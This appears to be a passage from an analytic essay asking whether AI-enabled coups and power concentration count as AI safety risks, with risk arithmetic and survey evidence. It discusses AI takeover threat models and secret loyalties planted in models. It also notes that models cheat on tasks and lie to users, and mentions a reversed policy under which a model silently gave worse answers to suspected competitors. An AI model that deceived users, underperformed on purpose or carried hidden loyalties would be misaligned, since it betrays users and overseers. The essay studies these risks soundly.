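The harm depends on what the rulers do. If they no longer need workers or soldiers, they lose a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated or alive. But generosity would also take a smaller share of their wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI-driven growth could give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. If the economy grew a hundredfold and a dictator kept 99 per cent of it, everyone else could still have as much, on average, as people have today. A ruler with a little goodwill could keep billions of people comfortable, but nobody could stop that ruler, or an heir, from changing course.

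Whether a comfortable dictatorship would be a catastrophe is a moral question. If only welfare matters, such a dictatorship might not be a catastrophe for the people living under it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, think freedom means not living at someone else's mercy. On their view, the subjects of an absolute ruler are unfree even while the ruler treats them kindly.

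Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling a loss of influence existential requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. They describe meaningful agency as people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements for using AI. Almost everyone would lack that ability under a dozen all-powerful rulers. It is reasonable to conclude that humanity would then have lost its agency, but this depends on the moral premise that a dozen people cannot stand in for everyone else.

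MacAskill and Moorhouse use a broader category that avoids some of this difficulty. They call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent of the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral people working together. If a world dictatorship would destroy half of that value, a decision that changed the probability of dictatorship by 0.2 percentage points would meet this threshold. Their list of grand challenges includes power concentration and value lock-in, alongside AI takeover and new weapons of mass destruction.

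This bar is much lower than the one for an existential catastrophe. It would cover a regime that permanently seized 1 per cent of all resources, and one that a revolution could overthrow but almost certainly wouldn't. People have a reason to prepare for a danger that meets this bar, even though humanity might not lose most of its future.

Davidson has suggested that a takeover by one person might be worse than a takeover by an AI. This has some merit, because developers try to train AI systems to be honest and harmless, and some of that training might survive in a system whose other goals had gone wrong. A person who seizes absolute power, by contrast, is likely to be unusually ruthless, and may want revenge or enjoy dominating people.

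On the other side, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for us. A human ruler would need a habitable planet and probably want other people around, while an AI might want neither, and extinction would end any hope of reform. Davidson left the comparison open in his AXRP interview, saying that which outcome someone prefers depends on "various philosophical considerations". The case for inclusion requires only that losing control to a few people would be bad enough to belong in the same discussion, even if losing control to an AI would be worse.

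### Whether it would last, and what AI contributes

Davidson ranks coups so highly mainly because the resulting regime could last. A terrorist with an engineered virus would find it very hard to kill everyone, especially if defenders had AI too, while a successful usurper would only have to hold on to power. This makes a long dictatorship easier to imagine than extinction by virus. Sienicki and Sienicki's standard also requires showing why the usual corrections would fail.

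Davidson described two of these corrections in an interview with 80,000 Hours. After a coup in the United States today, people would refuse to work for a government they considered illegitimate, and soldiers would hesitate to fire on protesters. Obedient AI would remove both obstacles for the coup's leaders, and it would do the same for an established autocracy.

Other ways of correcting a dictatorship might survive, including pressure from foreign rivals, plots by the engineers who maintain the AI, and the arrival of a more liberal successor. The claim that a regime would be permanent is therefore well supported only if it has no serious foreign rival, can check the loyalty of its own systems, and has fixed its goals in advance. A dictatorship in one country could still be reversible. Gradual disempowerment needs a separate argument for why people could never take back the decisions they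 had delegated.

One way to test the premise about AI's role is to imagine the same events without AI. One person with no human supporters could not then seize an established democracy, because nobody would carry out the orders. But generals and presidents have overthrown constitutions without AI, so for coups like these it is fair to count only the risk that AI adds. If AI raised a country's annual chance of a coup from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, it would be responsible for 0.3 percentage points.

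AI's role in these dangers is clearest at the global level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it "might itself become the hierarch". Superintelligence makes domination possible in both cases, and alignment determines whether the state or the superintelligence dominates.

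### What developers and governments could do

There is little point in listing these dangers as AI risks unless people who work on AI can affect them. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that transparency would be a good general remedy. Power is still widely distributed, and almost everyone who holds some of it would lose it in a takeover. Legislators, officers and company staff would therefore have a selfish reason to object if they knew whom an AI system obeyed and how it would respond to an order to help seize power. Davidson also favours developing at least two superhuman AI systems independently, so that people can use one to audit the other for secret loyalties.

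MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. They argue that people can't always leave such problems for a future superintelligence to solve. Agreements to share power, for example, are easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because a side with a large lead has much less reason to sign.

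Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures have more influence over human misuse of AI than over a sudden AI takeover. Once someone has released a misaligned system strong enough to disempower humanity, society can do little about the outcome. Misuse depends on who has access, what they want, what other resources they have and who is watching them, and laws and institutions can change all of these.

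These are plausible ways of reducing the risk, though none has faced a real test. They show that the fourth premise is reasonable, but not how large the reduction would be. A panel of AI experts was not very optimistic about how much such measures would help. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. They ranked power centralisation among the five most severe risks for the following five years. On average, they gave it a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against it. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators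 and standards bodies.

The survey is good evidence that many specialists already consider power centralisation a serious AI risk, but its figures are a poor guide to how likely a permanent dictatorship is. A loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths, or harm to institutions on the scale of "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equally bad. The experts gave every one of the 24 risks, including environmental harm, more than a 5 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. They also didn't assume that anyone had solved alignment.

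### The comparison with bioweapons

If a terrorist asks an AI system to help design a deadly virus, a system that is intent-aligned with the terrorist will help. Solving alignment in this sense does not remove the danger, and the intention to cause harm comes from a person. AI safety researchers still treat AI-assisted bioweapons as a catastrophic AI risk, and developers try to prevent them. It would be inconsistent to exclude AI-enabled coups merely because a human gives the orders or because solving alignment would not remove the danger.

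This parity argument removes two reasons for exclusion, but it can't show that coups are likely or severe. A critic could also accept the parity and conclude that neither danger is part of AI safety.

Researchers can measure how much AI helps with bioweapons by asking one group to plan an attack with a language model and another with only the internet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two such studies that found no significant difference, along with evidence from 2025 that newer models had become more useful. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that doing better on an information task does not prove that someone would succeed in a laboratory. A trial of whether AI helps a president dismantle a constitution would be much harder to design, so the case for counting coups as a catastrophic AI risk relies more on history and on reasoning about incentives.

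Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups above bioterrorism and cyberattacks because of those incentives. Very few people want to kill everyone, and governments and companies share an interest in keeping dangerous systems away from such people. Many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI because of the jobs they hold. Davidson considers coups second in importance only to AI takeover, but he thinks additional effort is worth more on coups because so few people work on them. He added that he had not thought in depth about the comparison with terrorism.

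The remedies also depend on who the attacker is. A developer can guard against bioweapons by screening its customers and training its models to refuse questions about viruses, but a plotter who runs the company may be able to switch those safeguards off. Power concentration can therefore belong on the same list as bioweapons and still need different protections, such as boards, regulators and auditors whom the head of the company can't overrule.

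### What solving alignment would do to the total risk

A simple calculation shows how much these dangers could matter. Let *s* be the probability that people solve alignment, *m* the probability of catastrophe if they don't, and *c* the probability of catastrophe if they do. The total risk is

(1 − *s*)*m* + *sc*.

As *s* approaches 1, the total falls to *c*, not zero. Suppose *m* is 40 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, both invented figures.

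| Chance of solving alignment | Risk from worlds without alignment | Risk from worlds with alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Alignment work lowers the total risk whenever *m* is greater than *c*. Here, each percentage point added to *s*, the chance of solving alignment, lowers it by *m* − *c*, or 0.3 points. But as *s* rises, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from worlds where alignment is solved. That share is a fifth when *s* is 50 per cent and more than two thirds when *s* is 90 per cent.

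The calculation also gives a rough guide to priorities. Each point taken off *c* lowers the total by *s*, which is 0.9 points when alignment is 90 per cent likely, while adding a point to *s* still lowers it by only 0.3. With these numbers, taking a point off *c* lowers the total more than adding a point to *s* whenever the chance of solving alignment is above 30 per cent. But cutting *c* by a point might cost far more, so the calculation alone doesn't show where money should go.

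Nobody knows the value of *c*. The pseudonymous writer nonplus guesses that there is about a 23 per cent chance of fewer than 25 people controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives and obeys its controllers. Using this guess as *c* counts every such outcome as a catastrophe, even rule by unusually kind people. If *m* stays at 40 per cent and *s* at 90 per cent, the total would be nearly 25 per cent. Bioweapons and other misuse would raise *c* further.

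The formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If they aren't, each probability must be multiplied by the size of the loss. If *m* is 40 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, solving alignment would still reduce the expected loss unless catastrophes in aligned worlds were more than four times as bad as those in unaligned ones. Someone could therefore agree with Davidson that a human dictator might be worse than an AI and still strongly support alignment research.

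It also assumes that raising *s* leaves *c* unchanged. If a new technique raised the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 60 per cent but made AI so easy to control that *c* doubled to 20 per cent, the total risk would rise from 25 to 28 per cent, even though *m* would still be twice *c*.

### When alignment itself adds to the danger

Some philosophers take this last possibility seriously. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider whether misalignment and misuse form an inescapable dilemma before settling on a trade-off between them. Their answer depends on whose goals a system serves. If it serves a limited group, nothing in its goals protects anyone else, but a system could instead serve everyone whose interests matter morally, which would leave nobody out. The definition of aligned AI therefore doesn't imply domination.

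Alignment can be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its controller's goals at one moment, while a dynamically aligned one keeps following them as they change. A plotter who has to revise a plan over several years needs a system closer to the dynamic kind. Dynamic alignment would also let a well-meaning controller correct mistakes, so removing it would increase the danger from misalignment.

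People can use many alignment methods to give an AI system whatever goals they like. One common method rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. Another, called constitutional AI, replaces most of the human feedback with feedback from an AI model. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that it could also make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Someone with the right access can even retrain a model that serves everyone so that it serves only that person.

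Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore give extra weight to measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess risks before release, making companies liable for harm and having them check who their customers are. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is harder to judge because it would keep a few companies from monopolising AI but also help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

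Davidson is less worried that alignment research adds to the danger of coups, because a plotter might attempt one even if alignment were unsolved, mistakenly believing the AI was loyal. He accepted on AXRP, though, that publicly solving alignment would make a coup more likely if everybody had known it was unsolved.

Simon Friederich goes further than Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who draw on his work. In 2023 he argued that liberal democracies should not make aligned AGI their goal. He wrote that anyone with a near-monopoly on such systems might have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". Even if the first people to hold this power behaved well, he thinks they or their successors would almost certainly abuse it eventually.

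Friederich's argument uses a distinction between transition risks and state risks. Misalignment is mainly a transition risk, which people face while they learn to build AGI and which nearly disappears once they have learned. Power over aligned AGI is a state risk, which continues for as long as the power exists. If the annual chance of catastrophic abuse is *h*, the chance of at least one such abuse in *n* years is

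1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

An annual chance of 0.5 per cent gives a risk of about 10 per cent over 20 years and 39 per cent over a century. The value of *c* therefore depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. The calculation assumes a constant annual chance, but better institutions could lower it.

Friederich doubts that rules about who may use AGI would be enough. A leader who broke the rules would still command machines that did not resist and were more powerful than the people trying to enforce the rules. He tentatively proposes AGI that no individual can direct and that society maintains across generations, somewhat like a constitutional court. He later came to think developers might have to slow down radically for the arrival of AGI to go well.

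His target is intent alignment, so the proposal is more compatible with alignment than it sounds. AGI that respected everyone's rights and refused to serve any one leader could still be value-aligned. The proposal's weakness is that no operator could correct such an AGI. If its builders got its values slightly wrong, the independence that kept a dictator from controlling it would also keep people from repairing it. The proposal reduces *c* but could increase *m*, so the calculation favours it only if builders can get those values right.

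### How official lists treat power concentration

AI developers recognised the danger early. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to avoiding uses of AI or AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role*, the company published new principles in 2026, in which chief executive Sam Altman promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* repeats the commitment under the heading of democratisation. These statements of purpose don't specify a level of capability at which the company would have to stop or add safeguards.

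Developers set such levels in their safety frameworks, which name the dangers they will test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to their causes. That framework identifies cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons as the most urgent areas, and its developer prefers not to spread effort across "a wide range of theoretical risks". To qualify, an outcome must have a plausible cause that testers can simulate, must do devastating harm, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A coup that produced an entrenched dictatorship could arguably meet all three conditions. Gradual disempowerment would have difficulty meeting the first condition, because decades of social change are hard to simulate.

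Some frameworks track capabilities that a usurper would need, but describe a different harm. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes Amazon's warning in its framework that AI that automates AI research could speed up the development of weapons and cyberattacks. Forethought expects that a chief executive could also plant secret loyalties in AI systems once AI research is automated. A company that already tests for this capability could add secret loyalties to its framework without designing a new test, although it would need different safeguards.

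Broader lists of AI risks include concentration of power. The 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues come from a review of 74 earlier frameworks, and power centralisation is listed separately from weapons and cyberattacks. Sienicki and Sienicki cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 and one other work for a list of possible civilisational harms that includes concentration of power.

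## The case for keeping these dangers separate from AI safety

Several lists of AI risks already include power concentration, but that does not settle who should deal with it. Some critics accept that obedient AI could help a tyrant but still think AI safety researchers should leave the problem to others. Their reasons vary and sometimes conflict.

### Whether a danger that survives alignment is a different problem

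A critic can argue that once an AI system does what its controller wants, any remaining harm comes from the controller's goals, and the AI is only the tool. Suppose a dam's floodgates sometimes open by themselves, and engineers fix them so that they open only on the operator's command. The operator could still flood the valley on purpose, but that would be a problem for the police and for whoever hires the operators, not for floodgate engineers. The critic would likewise place deliberate misuse of AI outside AI safety, because otherwise every war fought with AI would count as an AI risk, and so would any inequality that AI caused.

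Older definitions of AI safety support keeping these dangers separate. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes an influential 2016 paper that set out to reduce "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. A coup by obedient robots is harmful, but the person giving the orders intends it and the robots work as designed.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a broader definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Research on private concentration of power would then clearly count. They admit that many researchers use the term more narrowly and treat subjects such as bias, privacy and concentration of power as marginal. But they argue that the broader meaning would be more useful, because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, who gets funding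 and whom politicians consult as experts.

This reply accepts the conclusion that the critic thought absurd, that inequality caused by AI is an AI safety problem on this definition. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues might not find that strange, since "inequality & unemployment" was one of the five risks they gave a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. But a field that covers everything from the unauthorised use of artists' work to human extinction needs some other way to decide what matters most. Stead and Hobbs offer one for power by distinguishing extreme concentration from ordinary concentration. Counting only the harm that AI adds also excludes a border war that would have happened anyway.

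The critic's argument does show that a danger that would remain after alignment was solved isn't an alignment problem. Such a danger could still be an AI safety problem, as AI-assisted bioweapons are, unless "alignment" and "AI safety" mean the same thing. Some researchers stopped treating them as the same years ago. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) praises Andrew Critch and David Krueger for giving "existential safety" its own meaning and for distinguishing the delegation of tasks to AI from alignment.

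A more practical version of the objection is that someone who knows how to examine a neural network has no special knowledge of how to write a constitution, and may do it badly. That is a good reason for AI researchers to leave constitutions to lawyers, but not to ignore the problem, because some of the work needs their skills. The remedies that 80,000 Hours lists include technical work, such as auditing models for secret loyalties and protecting AI companies' systems from tampering by insiders, as well as legal measures, such as better contracts between companies and governments and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

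### Old dangers and old remedies

Tyranny and oligarchy are much older than computers, and people have developed remedies for them. Constitutions limit what rulers may do, competition law limits companies, and armies in democracies answer to civilians. On this view, the many people who already specialise in these remedies should take AI into account in their existing work, and a separate group of AI safety researchers would mostly rediscover what political scientists already know.

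People can worry about concentrated power without treating it as an AI catastrophe. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a survey of experts on European AI governance, in which 55 per cent were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies. This was their most common concern, ahead of disinformation at 46 per cent. Several added that they worried more about the near and medium term than about long-term existential risk.

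The economist Nick Silver (2026), in *The Machinery of Politics and AI (Part 1)*, calls alignment "an old problem". People want different things, so there is no single set of human interests to align AI with, and politics exists to manage the disagreement. Silver expects AI to serve whoever builds it, owns it or pays for it, within the limits set by regulation and public pressure. Society has also dealt with artificial agents before, in the form of corporations, whose dependence on staff, customers and shareholders arguably keeps them in check. This check has sometimes failed terribly, as with the East India Companies and the Royal African Company, usually where the company had far more power or information than the people it exploited. But coalitions have also defeated powerful wrongdoers, as when journalists, workers and politicians took on the American robber barons.

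Silver expected this comparison to be reassuring but found it wasn't. A company depends on its customers and shareholders, but many of these are other companies, and in future they could be AI systems. AI also acts so much faster than people that a coalition against a malevolent AI would have to consist of AI systems. Silver worries about AI as an independent actor, but the point about dependence applies equally to a human ruler with obedient machines.

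The old remedies for concentrated power all rely on people to carry them out. Judges have no army, so when they rule that a president's term has ended, they depend on officials, police officers and soldiers to stop taking the former president's orders. A competition authority can make a company sell a division because the managers would rather comply than go to prison, and because employees and banks would not help them defy the order for long. Civilian control of the army depends on officers who accept dismissal by elected leaders and refuse unlawful commands. 80,000 Hours therefore warns that huge differences in AI capability could undermine checks and balances designed for "a world which runs on human labour".

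Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi challenge the assumption behind this reply in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue that artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, rulers will still need people, such as the engineers an automated autocracy would depend on, and the old remedies will keep much of their force.

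No government has yet used AI to replace the people who carry out its most important orders, so ordinary political and legal remedies still work for now, at least where they worked before. A competition authority that blocks a dangerous merger this year can still rely on human managers, bankers and police officers to carry out its decision. In this respect, the case for relying on ordinary politics is stronger than its opponents usually admit. But using these remedies in time requires knowledge about AI that lawyers and generals don't usually have. The competition authority has to know which mergers will matter once AI can do most work, and a defence ministry buying robots has to know what they will do if a commander's orders conflict with the law.

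### Whether a wider definition dilutes the cause

Even if power concentration is an AI risk in principle, including it in AI safety could be a mistake in practice. A researcher who studies coups has less time to study misalignment, and a politician who might have understood one clear request may not follow a list of ten. The subject is also unusually likely to offend. People can warn about misaligned machines without accusing anyone, but warning that a head of state or the head of a company could use AI to become a dictator sounds like an attack on whoever holds the job at the time. That person's supporters may then start to see AI safety as a cause for the other side.

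This worry is sensible, but hardly anybody seems to have set it out in detail for power concentration, and there is little evidence that dilution has happened. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. The organisation's article on power concentration counts only "a few dozen people" working on that problem, and even fewer full time.

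Spending looks similarly uneven. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round, worth $4 million, for work on AI-enabled power concentration. These sums cover different things, and private donors have given more, but the figures don't suggest that work on power concentration has taken money from alignment.

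A simple model shows how much a small diversion of effort might cost. Suppose that every doubling of the number of people working on a problem achieves the same amount, *k*. One extra person among *N* then achieves an amount proportional to

*k* / *N*.

With 1,000 people working on alignment and 40 on power concentration, moving someone from the first problem to the second is worthwhile if doubling the effort on power concentration achieves more than 4 per cent as much as doubling the effort on alignment. That threshold is low, but the move could still fail to meet it if the people who switch are bad at the new job, or if research can hardly affect power concentration. The model also leaves out political attention, which may be much scarcer than researchers. 80,000 Hours itself advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly.

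The claim that discussing power concentration makes AI safety look partisan has even less evidence behind it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. If that is correct, discussing concentrated power, which the left has traditionally cared about, might make the cause less one-sided, but nobody has shown that it would.

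Others also think a wider definition could win allies. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that people who study present harms such as discrimination and people who study future catastrophes both worry about concentrated power, and that recognising this could reconcile them. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) writes that many people dismiss existential risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would go rogue. Nielsen thinks this is a mistake, because the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever used it. Both arguments are about how audiences would react, and an experiment that showed different messages to different voters would be better evidence.

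*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. The study used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and their supporting premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. Their disagreements about existential risk and about jobs came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. Disagreements about AI companions depended much more on values and definitions.

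The difference between disputes about forecasts and disputes about values matters because new evidence can help observers judge a forecast but not decide what to value. Power concentration might bring more disputes about values into AI safety, since it raises the question of who ought to rule. The study's result on jobs is mildly reassuring, because that debate is also about who wins and loses. But in its comparison of Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio on jobs, two of the four underlying disagreements were about values. Koçak and colleagues did not analyse power concentration as a separate topic, and their source, a podcast with many technical guests, is a poor guide to how voters or legislators argue.

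### Whether misalignment makes the question moot

Other critics think the whole discussion rests on the false assumption that someone will control superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, says the institute's research leaders would put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response.

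In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why MIRI's technical governance team is so pessimistic. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers in an AI system, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a particular goal. People can still trick current models into producing what their developers forbid, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

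Making a superintelligence obedient would also be hard. An order to secure the capital leaves thousands of choices open, and a superintelligence that got them slightly wrong could ruin the usurper along with everyone else. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex blog post, jokingly argues that if Dr Evil turned out to be able to control a superintelligence, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any usable control would be more than anyone has a right to expect.

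This view is that alignment probably won't be solved in time, which is compatible with the claim that danger would remain if it were. Total risk is (1 − *s*)*m* + *sc*, where *s* is the chance of solving alignment, *m* is the risk of catastrophe without alignment, and *c* is the risk that remains with it. If *m* is 100 per cent and *s* and *c* are both 10 per cent, the total is 91 per cent. Taking a percentage point off *c* would then lower the total by 0.1 points, while adding a point to *s* would lower it by 0.9. Someone who accepts these figures should care much more about alignment, or about delaying superintelligence until people have solved it, but work on reducing *c* would still have some value.

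Scher and colleagues list power concentration among the large-scale risks from advanced AI, together with engineered weapons and wars, but say that humanity "can probably survive" all of these. They think AI takeover is a greater risk and harder to reverse. A permanent dictatorship, though, could be an existential catastrophe even if its subjects survived.

Many experts don't share MIRI's near-certainty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that opinion on losing control of AI within several years "varies greatly". Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it modestly probable but severe enough to deserve attention. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad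 outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A 10 per cent chance of such an outcome would be alarming, but other futures would still be much more likely, including ones in which people control AI and misuse it.

It is harder to show that most experts put substantial weight on both dangers. Saeri and colleagues' panel, which rated power centralisation so highly, also gave "dangerous capabilities" an average 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. But that category combines misaligned AI with malicious users and accidents, so the figure isn't an estimate for misalignment alone. Averages also don't show whether the same experts worry about both risks. If half the panel gave the first risk 20 per cent and the second zero, and the rest did the reverse, both averages would be 10 per cent even though nobody took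 both risks seriously.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about AI that can do AI research by itself. In 17 transcripts, researchers worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, while power concentration came up in only six. One participant feared that the first organisation to automate research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. Power concentration was a minority concern in these interviews, but they were about automated research, and participants were not asked to compare the two dangers.

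Some well-known figures hold both concerns. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, counting both failures of the model itself and failures of "people, organizations, nation states". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects AI takeover and human extinction by default. Introducing an interview with him, Luisa Rodriguez says he also sees a 25 to 30 per cent chance of a better future, which includes democratic processes for choosing the values of superintelligent AI. If a handful of AI systems controlled the armies and the information people saw, someone would have to decide what those systems valued.

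The evidence therefore supports a modest reply to MIRI. Experts as a group take both dangers seriously, and so do some individual experts, clearly, but nobody has established that most of them do. This is enough to show that the question of control isn't moot, though someone as confident as MIRI's leaders can still reasonably put it second.

### How the concern could backfire

80,000 Hours acknowledges that warning about power concentration could give would-be usurpers ideas, and that people who stand to gain from concentrated power could organise against attempts to prevent it. Warnings could also prompt leaders to seize power because they expect someone else to do so first. If the critics from MIRI are right, such a race would be especially tragic, because none of the leaders could gain the control they sought.

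The scramble can happen even among leaders who would rather share power. Suppose a leader values the possible outcomes as follows, in invented numbers.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival tries to seize power |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader shows restraint** | 10 | 0 |
| **Leader tries to seize power** | 8 | 4 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival will try to seize power, restraint is worth 10(1 − *q*) to the leader and a power grab is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. Restraint is better only if *q* is below one third. A report that persuades the leader to raise its estimate of *q* from 20 to 40 per cent could therefore cause the kind of power grab it warned about. Measures that let each side see what the other is doing would instead lower *q*.

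A leader could also respond by installing allies. A president who fears that the head of an AI company might seize power could put a trusted friend in charge of supervising the company, giving the friend access to the same systems. 80,000 Hours similarly says that government oversight may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. It recommends less inflammatory language than "power grabs" and suggests focusing on audits and transparency, which are harder to misuse than detailed descriptions of how a coup could work. These precautions are plausible, though there doesn't seem to be a documented case of a warning about AI-enabled coups encouraging a leader to attempt one.

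The remaining worry is that spreading power too widely could weaken safeguards that dangerous technology needs. If one developer had all the most capable AI, it would not have to cut corners on safety to beat competitors, and terrorists could not use a careless rival's AI to help them make a bioweapon. If one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would also disappear. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously but notes that the struggle for that position could be extremely dangerous. It also thinks regulation and international agreements could reduce the other risks without a monopoly.

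In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues against centralising AI in the name of safety. Konwinski accepts that AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a few private companies are starting to decide who may work on the most advanced systems and which research is permissible. Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company was wrong to assume that the decision was its to make.

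Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could use the best models and enormous computing power without joining a private laboratory. The precedent is the early internet, whose designers kept the basic protocols open, and people built whole industries on them without asking permission. Konwinski also argues that openness makes technology safer by letting people challenge assumptions and find mistakes, as it did in aviation and medicine.

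That argument works best for accidents, where almost everyone wants to find the mistake. It works less well for weapons, because publishing an aircraft's flaw helps engineers, while publishing a way to make a virus more infectious also helps anyone who wants to use it. Konwinski does not support openness at all costs, so the commons would need rules about who could use its most dangerous systems, and someone to enforce them. Sharing that authority among many institutions would be safer than leaving it to one company, but it would still be a form of central control.

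The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues shows how sharply the two aims can conflict. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would approve and monitor those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a commons that trained something similar would use about four times the limit. The United States and China would lead the council in charge of the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is smaller than on the present course. They also argue that people who don't worry about misalignment could support a halt for its other benefits.

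A slowdown doesn't have to leave one developer in charge. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposed agreement between the major powers under which several companies in several countries would scale up AI slowly, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The slower pace is meant to reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the concentration of AI power in a few companies and countries. The plan would still need inspectors with considerable authority. But inspectors don't need to own the most capable AI to stop a training run, and an agreement could give that authority to rivals who monitor one another.

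### Reform without assuming superintelligence

Most of these disputes depend on the assumption that superintelligence may arrive soon and change society very quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) doesn't start from that assumption. The November essay, which announces the non-profit research organisation STABL, charts responses to AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation.

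Kapoor and colleagues find many people in two opposite corners of the chart. People in one corner expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They include many heads of AI companies and, surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics. People in the other corner treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and try to limit AI to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they think the next step is to ask how regulators could make trials quicker without making them less safe.

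Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It offered an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. They already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes. In the new essay, Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in the team's first tests. They still expect AI's effects on society to be limited by how slowly people and organisations change.

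They describe alignment as "only one part" of a broad set of defences and want resilience, the most neglected part, to become central. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they look for protections that don't depend on aligning those models or keeping them from spreading. On this view, it matters less whether power concentration is an AI catastrophe or a political problem. Stronger courts, better-informed regulators and independent auditors would be useful in either case, and a government could start on them without predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

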